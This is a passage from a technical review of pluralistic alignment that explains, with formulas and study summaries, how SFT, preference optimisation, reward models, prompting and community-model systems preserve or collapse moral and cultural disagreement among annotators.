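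Even a written answer can leave out the reasons behind a judgment. In one case, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first was concerned with accuracy, and the second with public safety and social order. An SFT example that contained only the verdict would be the same for both, even though they might well disagree about a report that was accurate but likely to cause a panic.

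For gambling, this means collecting advice as well as ratings. An Indonesian and an American who both rate gambling 2 out of 10 could respond very differently to a cousin who has just lost his savings gambling. One might insist that the family pay the debt, while the other might send him to a counsellor. If the SFT set contains only their ratings, the model has to infer each person's advice.

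## Training on preferences from people who disagree

Preference optimisation looks better suited to moral disagreement than SFT, because nobody has to write a single approved answer. Hundreds of people can compare two replies to "Is gambling wrong?", and the developer can train on all their choices. But the usual training objective can make the model give one kind of reply almost every time, even if only a narrow majority preferred it.

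### From a 55–45 split to 98–2

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use people's comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). They then train the language model to maximise

average of r(x, y) − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is its starting point (usually the model after SFT), and the second term is the KL penalty that keeps the two close. The model that maximises this objective is

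π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

The best possible model, π*, gives each response its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/λ) and divided by Z(x), which makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the best because the objective equals λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π*), and the KL term is smallest when π matches π*. DPO has the same optimum.

The rewards usually come from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the share of people who prefer response 1 to response 2 is

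1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Suppose 55% of annotators prefer "Yes, gambling is wrong" and 45% prefer "No, it's a personal choice". The reward gap between the two answers is then ln(55/45), or about 0.20. Training to the optimum multiplies the majority answer's starting odds by (55/45)^(1/λ).

| λ | Majority view's share, if it starts at 50% | Majority view's share, if it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
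| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A model that starts with an even split and trains with λ = 1 reproduces the annotators' split. But developers usually set λ between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). At λ = 0.1, an 80–20 split among annotators becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. Raising λ to 1 isn't a general solution, because a model that starts far from the annotators' split stays far from it, as the last column shows.

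Diverse annotators therefore do not by themselves produce a diverse model. Recruiting more Indonesians may change which answer wins, but the model will still give the winning answer nearly every time. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case "preference collapse", where a model trained with no KL penalty gives the majority's answer every time, even if the majority is only 51–49. They also prove that the distortion remains when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so better preference data can't remove it.

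Sometimes this sharpening is what a developer wants. Annotators disagree on 37% of cases in HH-RLHF, the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement is probably random error. If 80% of people answer a sum correctly and 20% make a mistake, the model should not be wrong 20% of the time. But a developer can't tell from the labels alone whether a 55–45 split comes from carelessness or moral disagreement.

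Sharpening can also favour Overton pluralism. Suppose a third response describes both views of gambling, and 60% of annotators prefer it to the "yes" answer. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and all three responses start out equally likely, the balanced response gets about 98% of the probability at λ = 0.1. The same sharpening that ruins distributional pluralism then produces a model that nearly always describes the disagreement, provided that someone included a balanced response among the candidates and annotators like it.

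Naming the country in each prompt separates the groups but can exaggerate the difference between them. If annotators' choices matched the Pew polls, 89% of Indonesians and 29% of Americans would prefer the answer that condemns gambling. At λ = 0.1, and with a starting model equally likely to give either answer, the optimal model would practically always condemn gambling for Indonesians but would do so in only about one in 8,000 answers for Americans. However, the models trained on PLURAL with DPO differed from one another far less than the countries did. The formula describes the optimum of training, and real runs can stop well short of it.

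### Whose ratings, and on what scale?

Developers also have to decide who rates the responses, what scale the raters use and how to combine their answers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied all three in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses on gender-related topics for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. An uncensored model wrote the responses, and was sometimes told to answer as, for example, someone who believes in patriarchy. Raters disagreed in about 85% of cases.

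The groups differed modestly in their ratings. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, which is roughly the difference between a 45% and a 50% chance. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five measures.

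The team then fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and used GPT-4o-mini to score their responses from 0 to 1. The table gives the average effects, which are changes from the model before fine-tuning except in the rows that compare groups.

| What the team varied | Effect |
|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | Toxicity 0.035 lower with women's |
| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher with liberals' |
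| White or Black participants' ratings | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher with White participants' |
| Rating scale | Toxicity down by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two |
| Handling of disagreement | Toxicity down by 0.242 with all ratings kept, 0.229 with the average, 0.158 with the majority vote, 0.146 with one rating chosen at random and 0.039 with unanimous cases only |
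| Optimisation method, training on both measures | Toxicity down by 0.159 with DPO and 0.020 with GRPO; emotional awareness up by 0.084 and 0.029 |

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several responses to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. DPO's advantage over it was large here, but one set-up isn't enough to show which method is better in general. Combining the two measures also weakened the effect on toxicity, which DPO had lowered by 0.243 when trained on toxicity ratings alone.

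Ali and colleagues argue that preserving disagreement makes models safer because dissent carries information. But keeping every rating also gives the model about three times as many ratings as keeping one per response, and the unanimous set leaves out most of the data. The amount of data can't fully explain the benefit, because the averaged set also had one label per response and did almost as well as the full set. Averaging removes individual dissent, though, so the benefit may come from recording *how* toxic a response is rather than from representing minorities. The comparison of rating scales has a similar problem, because the two-point version dropped all the neutral ratings.

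The outcome measures are weak evidence about pluralism. GPT-4o-mini judged every model by a single definition of toxicity, even though the study's raters disagreed about what is toxic. Nobody asked conservatives whether they preferred the model trained on conservatives' ratings. The results do show that training on a group's preferences measurably changes a model, which matters for developers considering separate models for different groups.

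### When native speakers mostly agree

Preference data can also teach a model things about a culture that its members mostly agree on. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about culture in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, including questions about social norms, proverbs and everyday habits. Native speakers rated responses from nine models from 1 to 10, and the highest- and lowest-rated responses to each question became a preference pair. Annotators agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.92), so sharpening does little harm here. The results also mostly concern cultural knowledge and tact, not contested moral views.

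The team trained four models that had already been through instruction tuning, using SFT and three preference methods. One of them, KTO, learns from responses marked good or bad individually, without needing to compare a pair. GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 10 against answers from people. Averaged over the three languages, the scores were:

| Training | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
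|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.64 | 5.23 | 3.24 | 2.66 |
| SFT on CARE | 5.13 | 4.44 | 3.31 | 1.88 |
| DPO on CARE | 6.01 | 5.55 | 3.95 | 2.78 |
| KTO on CARE | 6.19 | 5.53 | 3.87 | 2.89 |
| SimPO on CARE | 5.87 | 5.35 | 3.94 | 2.61 |

The three preference methods did about equally well, and on this data they clearly beat SFT. But SFT on a general instruction set did similar damage, so this isn't good evidence against cultural SFT. Further SFT on a small set may harm a finished chat model. CARE's pairs usually worked better than larger sets of general preference data, but in Arabic, Llama scored 3.88 after DPO on general data and 3.87 after DPO on CARE.

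Guo and colleagues also found that preference training helped little where a model had little prior knowledge. For example, Mistral's score for Japanese stayed at about 2.3 after DPO. They then tried the Swallow models, which other researchers had made by further pretraining and instruction-tuning the same models on Japanese text.

| Japanese score | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
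| Original model | 2.63 | 5.09 | 2.34 |
| Original model with DPO on CARE | 3.11 | 5.28 | 2.35 |
| Swallow version | 5.69 | 6.51 | 3.41 |
| Swallow version with DPO on CARE | 6.01 | 6.61 | 3.81 |

The Japanese training raised scores by 1.1 to 3.1 points, while DPO on CARE added at most 0.5. This is one of the few comparisons of cultural data at different training stages, and it fits the idea that a model needs to acquire knowledge before preference training can bring it out. But it isn't a fair test of the stages, because the Swallow models trained on different text and far more of it, and their extra training included both continued pretraining and instruction tuning.

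### Demonstrations against preference pairs

Sencar and colleagues come closer to separating the effects of SFT and preference data, since the same experts produced both sets within one Islamic normative framework. They started with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been further pretrained on Arabic and English, and ran full post-training on it three times. One run used only ordinary data. Another added the experts' SFT examples, which made up less than 0.1% of the total. The third added both those examples and the experts' preference pairs, which made up nearly 3% of all pairs.

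Three senior experts compared the models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written which.

| Comparison | Without the extra data preferred | With the extra data preferred | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, or with expert SFT examples added | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Ordinary data, or with both expert sets added | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
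| Expert SFT examples, or with expert pairs also added | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The expert SFT examples made a large difference, and their effect survived DPO on about 190,000 ordinary pairs. That makes sense if the two responses in an ordinary pair usually express similar values, because training on such pairs would then do little to change the model's moral positions. The expert pairs added a small improvement that was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). Most of them reused the SFT prompts, with an expert's answer as the preferred response, so they contained little new information. The experiment didn't include a model trained on the expert pairs without the expert SFT examples, so its results don't show how much the pairs would help alone.

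The SFT effect may be smaller than these results suggest. The judges had helped develop the framework and had written the test questions. Each judge preferred the expert-trained model overall, but they often disagreed about individual answers, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of only 0.18 for the first comparison. The expert-trained model's answers averaged 340 words, compared with 152 for the ordinary model, and longer answers were more likely to win. Some of the extra length was intentional, because the framework calls for context and for recognised differences between scholars.

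The experts also saw that some answers stated a disputed position as settled, while others discussed the dispute instead of answering a question that the framework could answer. A developer who rewards a model for mentioning disagreement could easily make the second kind of answer more common.

### Ways to keep more than one view

One remedy is to change the objective so that it stops amplifying majorities. The KL penalty does two jobs: it keeps the model near its starting point, and it keeps its answers varied. Slocum and colleagues give each job its own weight in a method called Soft Preference Learning. With α as the weight on variety, the optimum becomes

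π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(λ/α) exp(r(x, y)/α)

Setting α equal to λ gives ordinary RLHF. With α = 1, λ = 0.1 and annotators split 55–45, the trained model gives the majority view in 55% of its answers if it started at 50%, and in just under 50% if it started at 10%. So the model ends up near the annotators' split even when it started far from it.

A high α lowers quality because it also preserves answers that some annotators chose by mistake. The team found that models worked best at a setting between ordinary RLHF and α = 1. Raising the sampling temperature of a finished model takes less compute, but it damages the text sooner. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the DPO model's two-sentence stories about a doctor broke down into fragments of code. The experiments measured variety in chat, success on maths problems and calibration, so nobody yet knows how well the method would preserve a 55–45 split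 of opinion on gambling.

Xiao and colleagues propose a related remedy, replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied answers. It brought two small models 30% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF did. But a closer match doesn't help Indonesians if the reward model misrepresents them.

Both methods need data that keep each annotator's vote. Under the ordinary objective, keeping the votes only makes the reward gap more accurate, and training then amplifies that gap.

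Developers could also train a separate reward model for each group. Suppose group A, with 55% of the people, gives "yes" a reward of 1 and "no" a reward of 0, while group B does the reverse. Both give a balanced answer 0.5. Weighted by group size, the average reward is highest for "yes", at 0.55. If the developer instead trains the model to maximise the reward of whichever group is less satisfied, the balanced answer scores highest, because each of the others leaves one group with 0. The developer could also use only the reward model that matches the user's stated perspective, which would suit steerable pluralism.

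Each separate reward model needs enough data from its group, and someone has to choose the groups. Bradley-Terry rewards are also hard to compare between groups, because adding the same amount to all of a group's scores changes none of its predicted preferences. Groups are rarely unanimous either. Agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 within the groups that Ali and colleagues used for training, so a "conservative" or "female" reward model would also hide a lot of disagreement. They trained models on one group's ratings, which gives some evidence that separation changes behaviour, but they used DPO and didn't combine reward models.

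A developer can also keep the ordinary objective and reward pluralistic responses directly. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, the reward for a response is the sum of three parts:

- **Coverage:** up to 1.5 points for the share of a list of reference views that the response includes.
- **Uniqueness:** up to 0.3 points for the share of its views that don't repeat one another.
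- **Format:** up to 0.2 points for presenting the views in a set layout, followed by a summary.

Amplifying the best-scoring response is no longer a problem, since that response contains several views. The researchers used a small similarity model to determine whether two statements express the same view, and matched each reference view to at most one statement in the response. They used SFT on 16,000 examples to teach the model the layout, then GRPO on 12,000 prompts.

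Their main score estimates how strongly the responses imply the reference views, from 0 to 100. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 21.0 to 47.2 without prompting it for several perspectives, while GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when prompted for them. The advantage was smaller on an outside benchmark of how well responses represent people's views. The trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.428 on it, compared with 0.337 for the original model when asked for several views and 0.441 for GPT-5.4.

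The uniqueness reward was necessary because without it, responses kept getting longer during training as the model added statements to increase coverage. But giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage cut the main score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 54.6 to 43.7 on questions with five reference views.

The reference views are a more serious limitation. A language model wrote them and people then reviewed them, though the paper calls them human perspectives. A model trained this way learns to cover the views that another model generated, which may leave out the ones a developer most wants to add. A natural next step would be to replace them with views collected from Indonesians, Italians and Americans. The reward also gives no credit for recognising that a question has only one reasonable answer.

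### Values that come with the reward model

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model to output a score instead of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reward model keeps values from the language model. They had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. In an earlier comparison of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preferences, one ranked "Love" first and the other ranked "Freedom" first.

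The team then trained its own reward models on Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start of training. With about 77,000 preference pairs, it narrowed early but levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. Roughly 100,000 pairs or more largely removed the difference between Llama and Gemma, but did not close the gap between Qwen and the other two. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already differed in the same direction in the probabilities they gave to these words, before any instruction tuning.

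Pretraining therefore affects the starting probabilities π₀ for preference optimisation, and it can also affect the reward r through the model that the reward model is built on. The effect through the reward could be much stronger, because the optimum depends on r divided by λ. If people like two answers equally but the reward model has kept a bias of 0.20 toward one of them, starting probabilities of 50% each become 88% and 12% at λ = 0.1. Documents about Indonesian morals added in pretraining or midtraining might thus change a chatbot's answers through the reward model, if the developer builds it on the same base model.

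That last step is a guess, because Christian and colleagues compared model families that differ in much more than their moral data, scored single words, and did not use their reward models to train a chatbot. Still, a developer can easily check for the risk before any reinforcement learning by giving the reward model pairs of equally well-written answers that take opposite sides on gambling, then comparing its scores with the choices of the people it is supposed to represent.

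## Supplying values in the prompt after training

All the methods so far change the weights of the model that answers the user. Developers who use someone else's model often can't do this, and those who can may not want to retrain whenever a new poll comes out. Both can still supply moral data at inference time by adding it to the prompt or having other models contribute to the answer. These methods are quick to try and easy to reverse, but they rely on the model's ability to use the added information, which post-training can weaken.

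### What to put in front of the question

The shortest addition to a prompt is a label, such as "The user is from Indonesia." It has no moral content, so the model has to rely on what it learned about Indonesian views in training. A principle, such as "Put religious duty before personal choice", contains a moral view, but the model still has to work out what it implies for a lottery ticket or an office sweepstake.

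With retrieval, a search program looks through a collection of sermons, interviews or survey reports and pastes the most relevant passages into the prompt. This can supply arguments that the model never learned, and the developer can update the collection at any time. The model's answer depends on what is in the collection and how the program ranks the passages. A search for Indonesian views on gambling could easily return five religious rulings and nothing by an Indonesian who plays cards for money.

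### Four ways to mention a country

Small differences in how a prompt mentions a country can matter a lot. In a July 2026 test, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models it describes as frontier models. The test used 13 language-country pairs, such as Arabic and Jordan, and compared four prompts. One contained only the question, in the local language. The others added "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan" or "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"

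The score is the same kind of difference that Wu and Bodhwani recommend. It measures how much closer the answer was to the survey than the model's answer to the plain English question, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1. A negative score means the answer was further from the survey.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
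| "I am from …" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from …" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from … would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language did little or made things worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the models, while Claude did about equally well with all three country prompts. Even the good results are modest. GPT-5.4's distance from the survey fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini's slightly higher score is based on fewer questions, because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction prompts, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4. Many of Gemini's refusals were in Arabic.

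The last three prompts roughly correspond to having learned about a view, voicing it and taking it into account unasked. Averaged over all 13 pairs, GPT-5.4's gain is 0.073 when it predicts the answer of someone from the country, 0.031 when it plays that person and 0.007 when the user only mentions being from there. It seems to have learned more about national opinion than it uses. It's debatable whether it should use more, since a Jordanian who asks for advice about gambling may not want to hear what most Jordanians think. A developer who wants this could have the model first predict how people in the country would answer and then use the prediction when writing its reply, though the study didn't test that.

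The experiment has two weaknesses. First, each model answered each question only once per prompt and language-country pair, and a single answer can't match a divided population. The 21,008 responses come from 101 questions, 13 language-country pairs and 16 combinations of model and prompt. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, a model that switches from "no" to "yes" only reduces its distance from the survey from 0.6 to 0.4. The scores therefore show whether a model moved toward a more typical answer, but they don't measure disagreement within a country. Second, every prompt ended by telling a model that was unsure to choose the option closest to "your view", which may have interfered with the prompts that asked for somebody else's view.

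A country label seems to help most when the country differs from the model's default in well-known ways, which is also where stereotypes are easiest to produce. When the models made predictions, Jordan showed the largest gain for three of the four, and gains were also large for Egypt, India and China. GPT-5.4 improved by only 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States, and Qwen got worse for both. By topic, GPT-5.4 gained 0.187 on religion and science but 0.076 on morality and worldview. It greatly overestimated how much Indians trust institutions and missed the high trust reported in China.

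Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three models built for particular languages. With the prediction prompt, the Arabic model Jais moved slightly away from the answers of people in Arabic-speaking countries (−0.022), while GPT-5.4 moved 0.114 closer. The Hindi model Airavata roughly tied with Claude on India. The Russian model YandexGPT beat GPT-5.4 when told to answer as a Russian (0.020 versus 0.012), but did much worse than GPT-5.4 when asked for a prediction (0.010 versus 0.081). As with other regional models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regional training. Still, a developer choosing between finished products may do better with a strong general model and a well-worded prompt.

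### Consulting smaller models

A label in the prompt only draws on what the main model learned in training. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) adds a pool of smaller "community" models, each trained on text from a particular culture or political perspective. The main model's weights stay fixed, and the moral data enters through the training of the community models.

*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) explains that the system has one mode for each kind of pluralism. In Overton mode, several community models comment on the question and the main model summarises their comments. In steerable mode, the main model picks the most suitable community model and bases its answer on that model's comment. In distributional mode, the system combines the community models' probabilities for each next token. For a question about gambling, a system in this mode with an Indonesian and an American model could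 weight the two by population, or by whatever mix the developer wants.

A developer can add a community by training one more small model and connecting it to the main one, which keeps Indonesian examples from overwriting American ones. Several models then have to run for each question, but *Modular Pluralism* argues that a few models with 7 billion parameters add little to the computation needed for a main model with hundreds of billions. Finding enough text to represent each community is harder, especially for people who belong to several.

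*Cultural Palette* (Yuan, Di and colleagues, 2024) uses one community model per continent. GPT-4o answered PRISM's questions from the perspectives of Africa, America, Asia, Europe and Oceania, giving 39,025 question-and-answer pairs, and the team trained the five models with preference optimisation. When someone asks about a particular country, all five models draft an answer, and a "meta agent" reworks the drafts into a final answer from that country's point of view. The meta agent is itself a blend of the five trained models that varies with the prompt, so Cultural Palette is only partly an alternative to changing the main model's weights.

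The researchers compared several methods on GlobalOpinionQA questions for 18 countries. Scores measure how closely the system's distribution of answers matches the survey's, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 63.8 | 61.2 |
| Prompt asking for diverse values | 66.4 | 61.6 |
| Modular Pluralism | 73.8 | 69.5 |
| Cultural Palette | 75.9 | 73.6 |

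Both multi-model systems beat the prompt, but the prompt was a weak baseline because its instruction, to give a response that "reflects diverse values and perspectives", is poorly suited to a model that has to match one country. The 66.4 may also be wrong, because Llama's prompting scores in all 18 countries are identical to those printed for a version of Qwen trained on all the cultures together. This is almost certainly a copying error.

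A high similarity score doesn't prove much, either. On a question where people split 80–20, a system that always guessed 50–50 would score over 90 under the paper's formula. Yuan and colleagues also report the correlation between each system's distributions and the survey's, which was 0.555 for Cultural Palette and −0.044 for Modular Pluralism. Modular Pluralism therefore got respectable similarity scores with no sign that its distributions reflected which answers were popular where.

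Removing the drafts from the continent models lowered Llama's score by about 4 points, and removing the blended meta agent lowered it by about 5. But a single model represents all of Asia, including Russia, India, China and Thailand, and GPT-4o generated all the training answers from its own assumptions about each continent.

### What earlier studies found about post-training

A prompt can bring out a range of views only if the model can still produce them. Two 2024 studies compared pretrained base models with post-trained versions.

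Sorensen and colleagues measured how far models' answers were from those of people in Japan, the United States and Germany, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions of answers are identical. The distance from Japanese answers rose after post-training, from 0.33 to 0.51 for Gemma 7B and from 0.40 to 0.55 for Llama 2 13B. Even before post-training, both models were further from Japanese answers than Americans were (0.26). The distance grew in every model family for all three countries, although for GPT-3 and Japan it rose only from 0.42 to 0.43. On a separate personality test, it grew for every family except GPT-3, whose post-trained version was closer to people. OpenAI had not confirmed that the two GPT-3 models were the base and post-trained versions of the same model.

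The second study, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, looked at written answers to 434 controversial yes-or-no questions. The researchers sampled five answers per question from each of two models, Llama 2 7B and its post-trained version, Llama 2 Chat, and used GPT-4 to label the answers' stances. The base model mostly answered yes or no. The chat model presented both sides much more often, but its five answers were more alike. The average vocabulary overlap between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model, and the average length rose from 37 to 412 words.

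Some of this narrowing occurred without post-training. When the researchers put three example questions and answers in the base model's prompt, without changing its weights, its helpfulness rating rose from 2.2 to 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for the chat model. Its answers also became more alike, with an overlap of 0.23. Part of what looks like damage from training may just be the effect of specifying more clearly what a good answer looks like.

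*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the opposite. The researchers compared 20 models with the World Values Survey and a 2013 Pew survey. For most models, they took the difference in probability between a sentence such as "In Indonesia, gambling is ethical" and the same sentence ending in "unethical", then correlated these differences with national opinion. They concluded that larger and instruction-tuned models often matched people better. The correlation with the World Values Survey was 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for Gemma 9B, but near zero or negative for several older models.

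The evidence that instruction tuning caused this is weak. The instruction-tuned models Llama 3.3 70B and Dolly scored only 0.04 and −0.25. The GPT-4o models gave numerical ratings directly because their token probabilities weren't available, so their scores aren't comparable with the others. The researchers included Bloom and BloomZ to examine the effect of instruction tuning, but the Bloom they tested has about 300 times as many parameters as BloomZ, and no survey has a correlation for both.

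Mohammadi and colleagues tested what models know about national differences, not how varied the models' own answers are, so even a clean result wouldn't contradict the 2024 findings.

### Training a model toward one side

Unlike these studies, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) trained a model and tracked how its ability to take up other views changed. It used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas built on six cultural dimensions described by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. Each dimension has two poles, such as individualism and collectivism, and each question offers one action for each pole. One question asks what to do when you disagree with a team leader. The egalitarian answer is to defend your view, and the hierarchical answer is to defer to the leader's experience.

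The researchers used SFT to train copies of Llama 3.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 to choose one pole's answer every time. With two poles for each of six dimensions, this made 12 runs per model. They kept back all the questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing. They then tested three things:

- **Default:** which answer the model chooses when the prompt names no perspective.
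- **Steering:** whether it follows each pole when told to do so "without exception". A question counts only if the model follows both.
- **Recognition:** whether it can tell which answer fits a described pole, when told that its own preference doesn't matter. Again, it has to get both poles right.

The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 on questions it wasn't trained on. The last column describes a later repair. The default starts at 50% because the runs toward opposite poles cancel out.

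| Test | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both poles when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both poles' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The training was meant to change the default, so the loss of steering is the more surprising result. A model trained toward hierarchy would choose to defer to the team leader even when the prompt called for equal standing. Most of the loss came early, with steering down to 27% after 48 of roughly 1,400 training steps. The loss was just as large on the work and family questions, so the models had learned to favour a value rather than just a list of answers.

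Dierking and colleagues also tested preference optimisation with DPO. GPT-4.1 mini's default moved almost entirely to the trained pole whatever the weight of the KL penalty, λ, but steering fell below 25% when λ was 0.05 and stayed above 80% when λ was 2. A strong penalty therefore let the model take on a new default while keeping most of its ability to express the other view, though a λ of 2 is at least 20 times what developers normally use.

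In RLHF on Llama 3.1, a smaller λ also made steering on multiple-choice questions decline faster. But in written answers, the loss of steerability depended on how long training lasted, and models with a larger λ tended to end up less steerable. The effect of more pressure evidently varies by method and test.

The team then simulated disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on some of the questions used to train the reward model. With the smallest λ, the trained pole was the default on 92% of questions when all the labels agreed, 93% when 25% were reversed, and 70% when 45% were reversed. The reward model had therefore turned a 75% majority into near-unanimity before RLHF could amplify it. The experiment exaggerates the risk to real minorities, because the reversed questions were chosen at random and the reward model could not learn where the minority view applied. A religious minority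 that disagrees about gambling and alcohol but not about tax would leave a pattern that the reward model could learn.

### Unable or unwilling?

A model may fail to follow an instruction because it can't identify which answer fits the requested view, or because it gives its usual answer even though it can. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognize the fitting answer, so the researchers conclude that failed recognition accounts for most of the loss.

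"Unable" may be too strong, though. A model that has learned to pick the hierarchical answer from any pair would fail both tests even if it still understood equality. The written answers support this reading. The team removed the answer options, and a GPT-5.6-Luna judge rated how well each response followed the instruction on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 7 meant fully following it. When told to take the pole opposed to its training, Llama 3.1 scored 6.28 before SFT and 5.12 after it. On average, it still argued for the requested side when it could write freely, a much smaller loss than on the multiple-choice questions, where its rate of picking the requested option fell from 88% to 0.9% near the end of training.

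The repair also suggests that the models had retained the other view. The team further trained the one-sided Llama models only on recognition questions, where the right answer was sometimes one pole's and sometimes the other's. After a few steps, steering was above 90%, and the models still defaulted to the trained pole on 90% of questions. Because the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, the models may partly have relearned to respond to that kind of instruction.

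This repair had side effects. In one of the 12 runs, the default reverted, and the model chose the trained pole on only 35% of questions. In another, only 21% of the written answers were usable, compared with an average of 87%.

A smaller experiment with Pew questions complicates the link between recognition and steering. The opposing sides were groups, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, and the questions were ones on which their majorities disagreed. Before any training, the model followed both groups on only 46% of the political questions and recognised both groups' answers on 13%. This was much worse than on CDEval, perhaps because the CDEval prompts described a principle, while here the model had to know what a group believes. One-sided SFT lowered steering to 31% but raised recognition to 33%, so a loss of recognition can't explain the fall in steering.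 Recognition training still raised steering to 66%, well above the initial 46%.

The training in these experiments was deliberately one-sided, and each result comes from one run per setting. Deployed models train on many objectives at once, so the figures don't show how steerable those models are. A closer match would be a company that fine-tunes a model on one community's answers and assumes that a prompt can still bring out other communities' answers. It would be sensible for that company to test both sides and mix in recognition questions, which are easy to make from survey data. One question could ask which of two replies an Indonesian who accepts gambling would give, and the next could ask the same about one who opposes it.

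### Setting the mix of views directly

Recognition training leaves the one-sided default in place. To change the default itself, Dierking and colleagues add a term to the RLHF objective, which becomes

average reward − λ KL(π ‖ π₀) − μ KL(p ‖ q)

The first two terms are the usual ones. In the third, p is the share of the model's responses that express each view, q is the share the developer wants, and μ sets how much a mismatch costs. If each response expresses one view, the best possible model gives view s a share proportional to

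p_RLHF(s)^(1−w) × q(s)^w, where w = μ / (λ + μ)

Here p_RLHF(s) is the share that view would get under ordinary RLHF. The resulting share falls between that and the target, and a larger μ brings it closer to the target. For the annotators who split 55–45 on gambling, with λ = 0.05 and an even start, ordinary RLHF makes the model give the majority view 98% of the time. If the developer sets a 55–45 target, the majority's share falls to 89% with μ = 0.05 and to 59% with μ = 1. Within each view, the model is still more likely to give the responses that the reward model scores highest, so a developer can get varied answers without accepting badly written ones.

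Unlike the remedies that Slocum, Xiao and their colleagues proposed, this method lets the developer choose the target separately from the preference data. For example, the developer could use the Pew figures for Indonesia as the target even if no Indonesian had rated a response.

The practical version, called stance-distribution matching, uses two language-model judges. One identifies prompts relevant to the chosen dimension, and the other rates each sampled response on a seven-point scale between the poles. The training program tracks how often each stance has appeared recently and gives extra reward to responses whose stance is below its target frequency.

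The tally covers all relevant prompts together, because estimating the mix for each one would take too many samples. A model could therefore condemn gambling every time and defend divorce every time, and still achieve an even balance between traditional and liberal answers.

In a preliminary test, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model twice, each time rewarding one pole of one dimension and setting a target mix of stances on another. In the first run, the share of answers favouring competitive achievement, the rewarded pole, rose from 43% to 97%, and the KL divergence between the model's stances on hierarchy and their target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the share favouring indulgence rose from 82% to 91%. The divergence on individualism fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mostly because neutral answers dropped from 24% to 14%.

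Both targets gave no weight to neutral answers. That suits distributional pluralism but works against Overton pluralism, because the judge's neutral score includes responses that seriously consider both sides. A developer who wanted balanced answers would need a target that includes them. The researchers also haven't tested whether the method preserves steering.

### Practising on many people's answers

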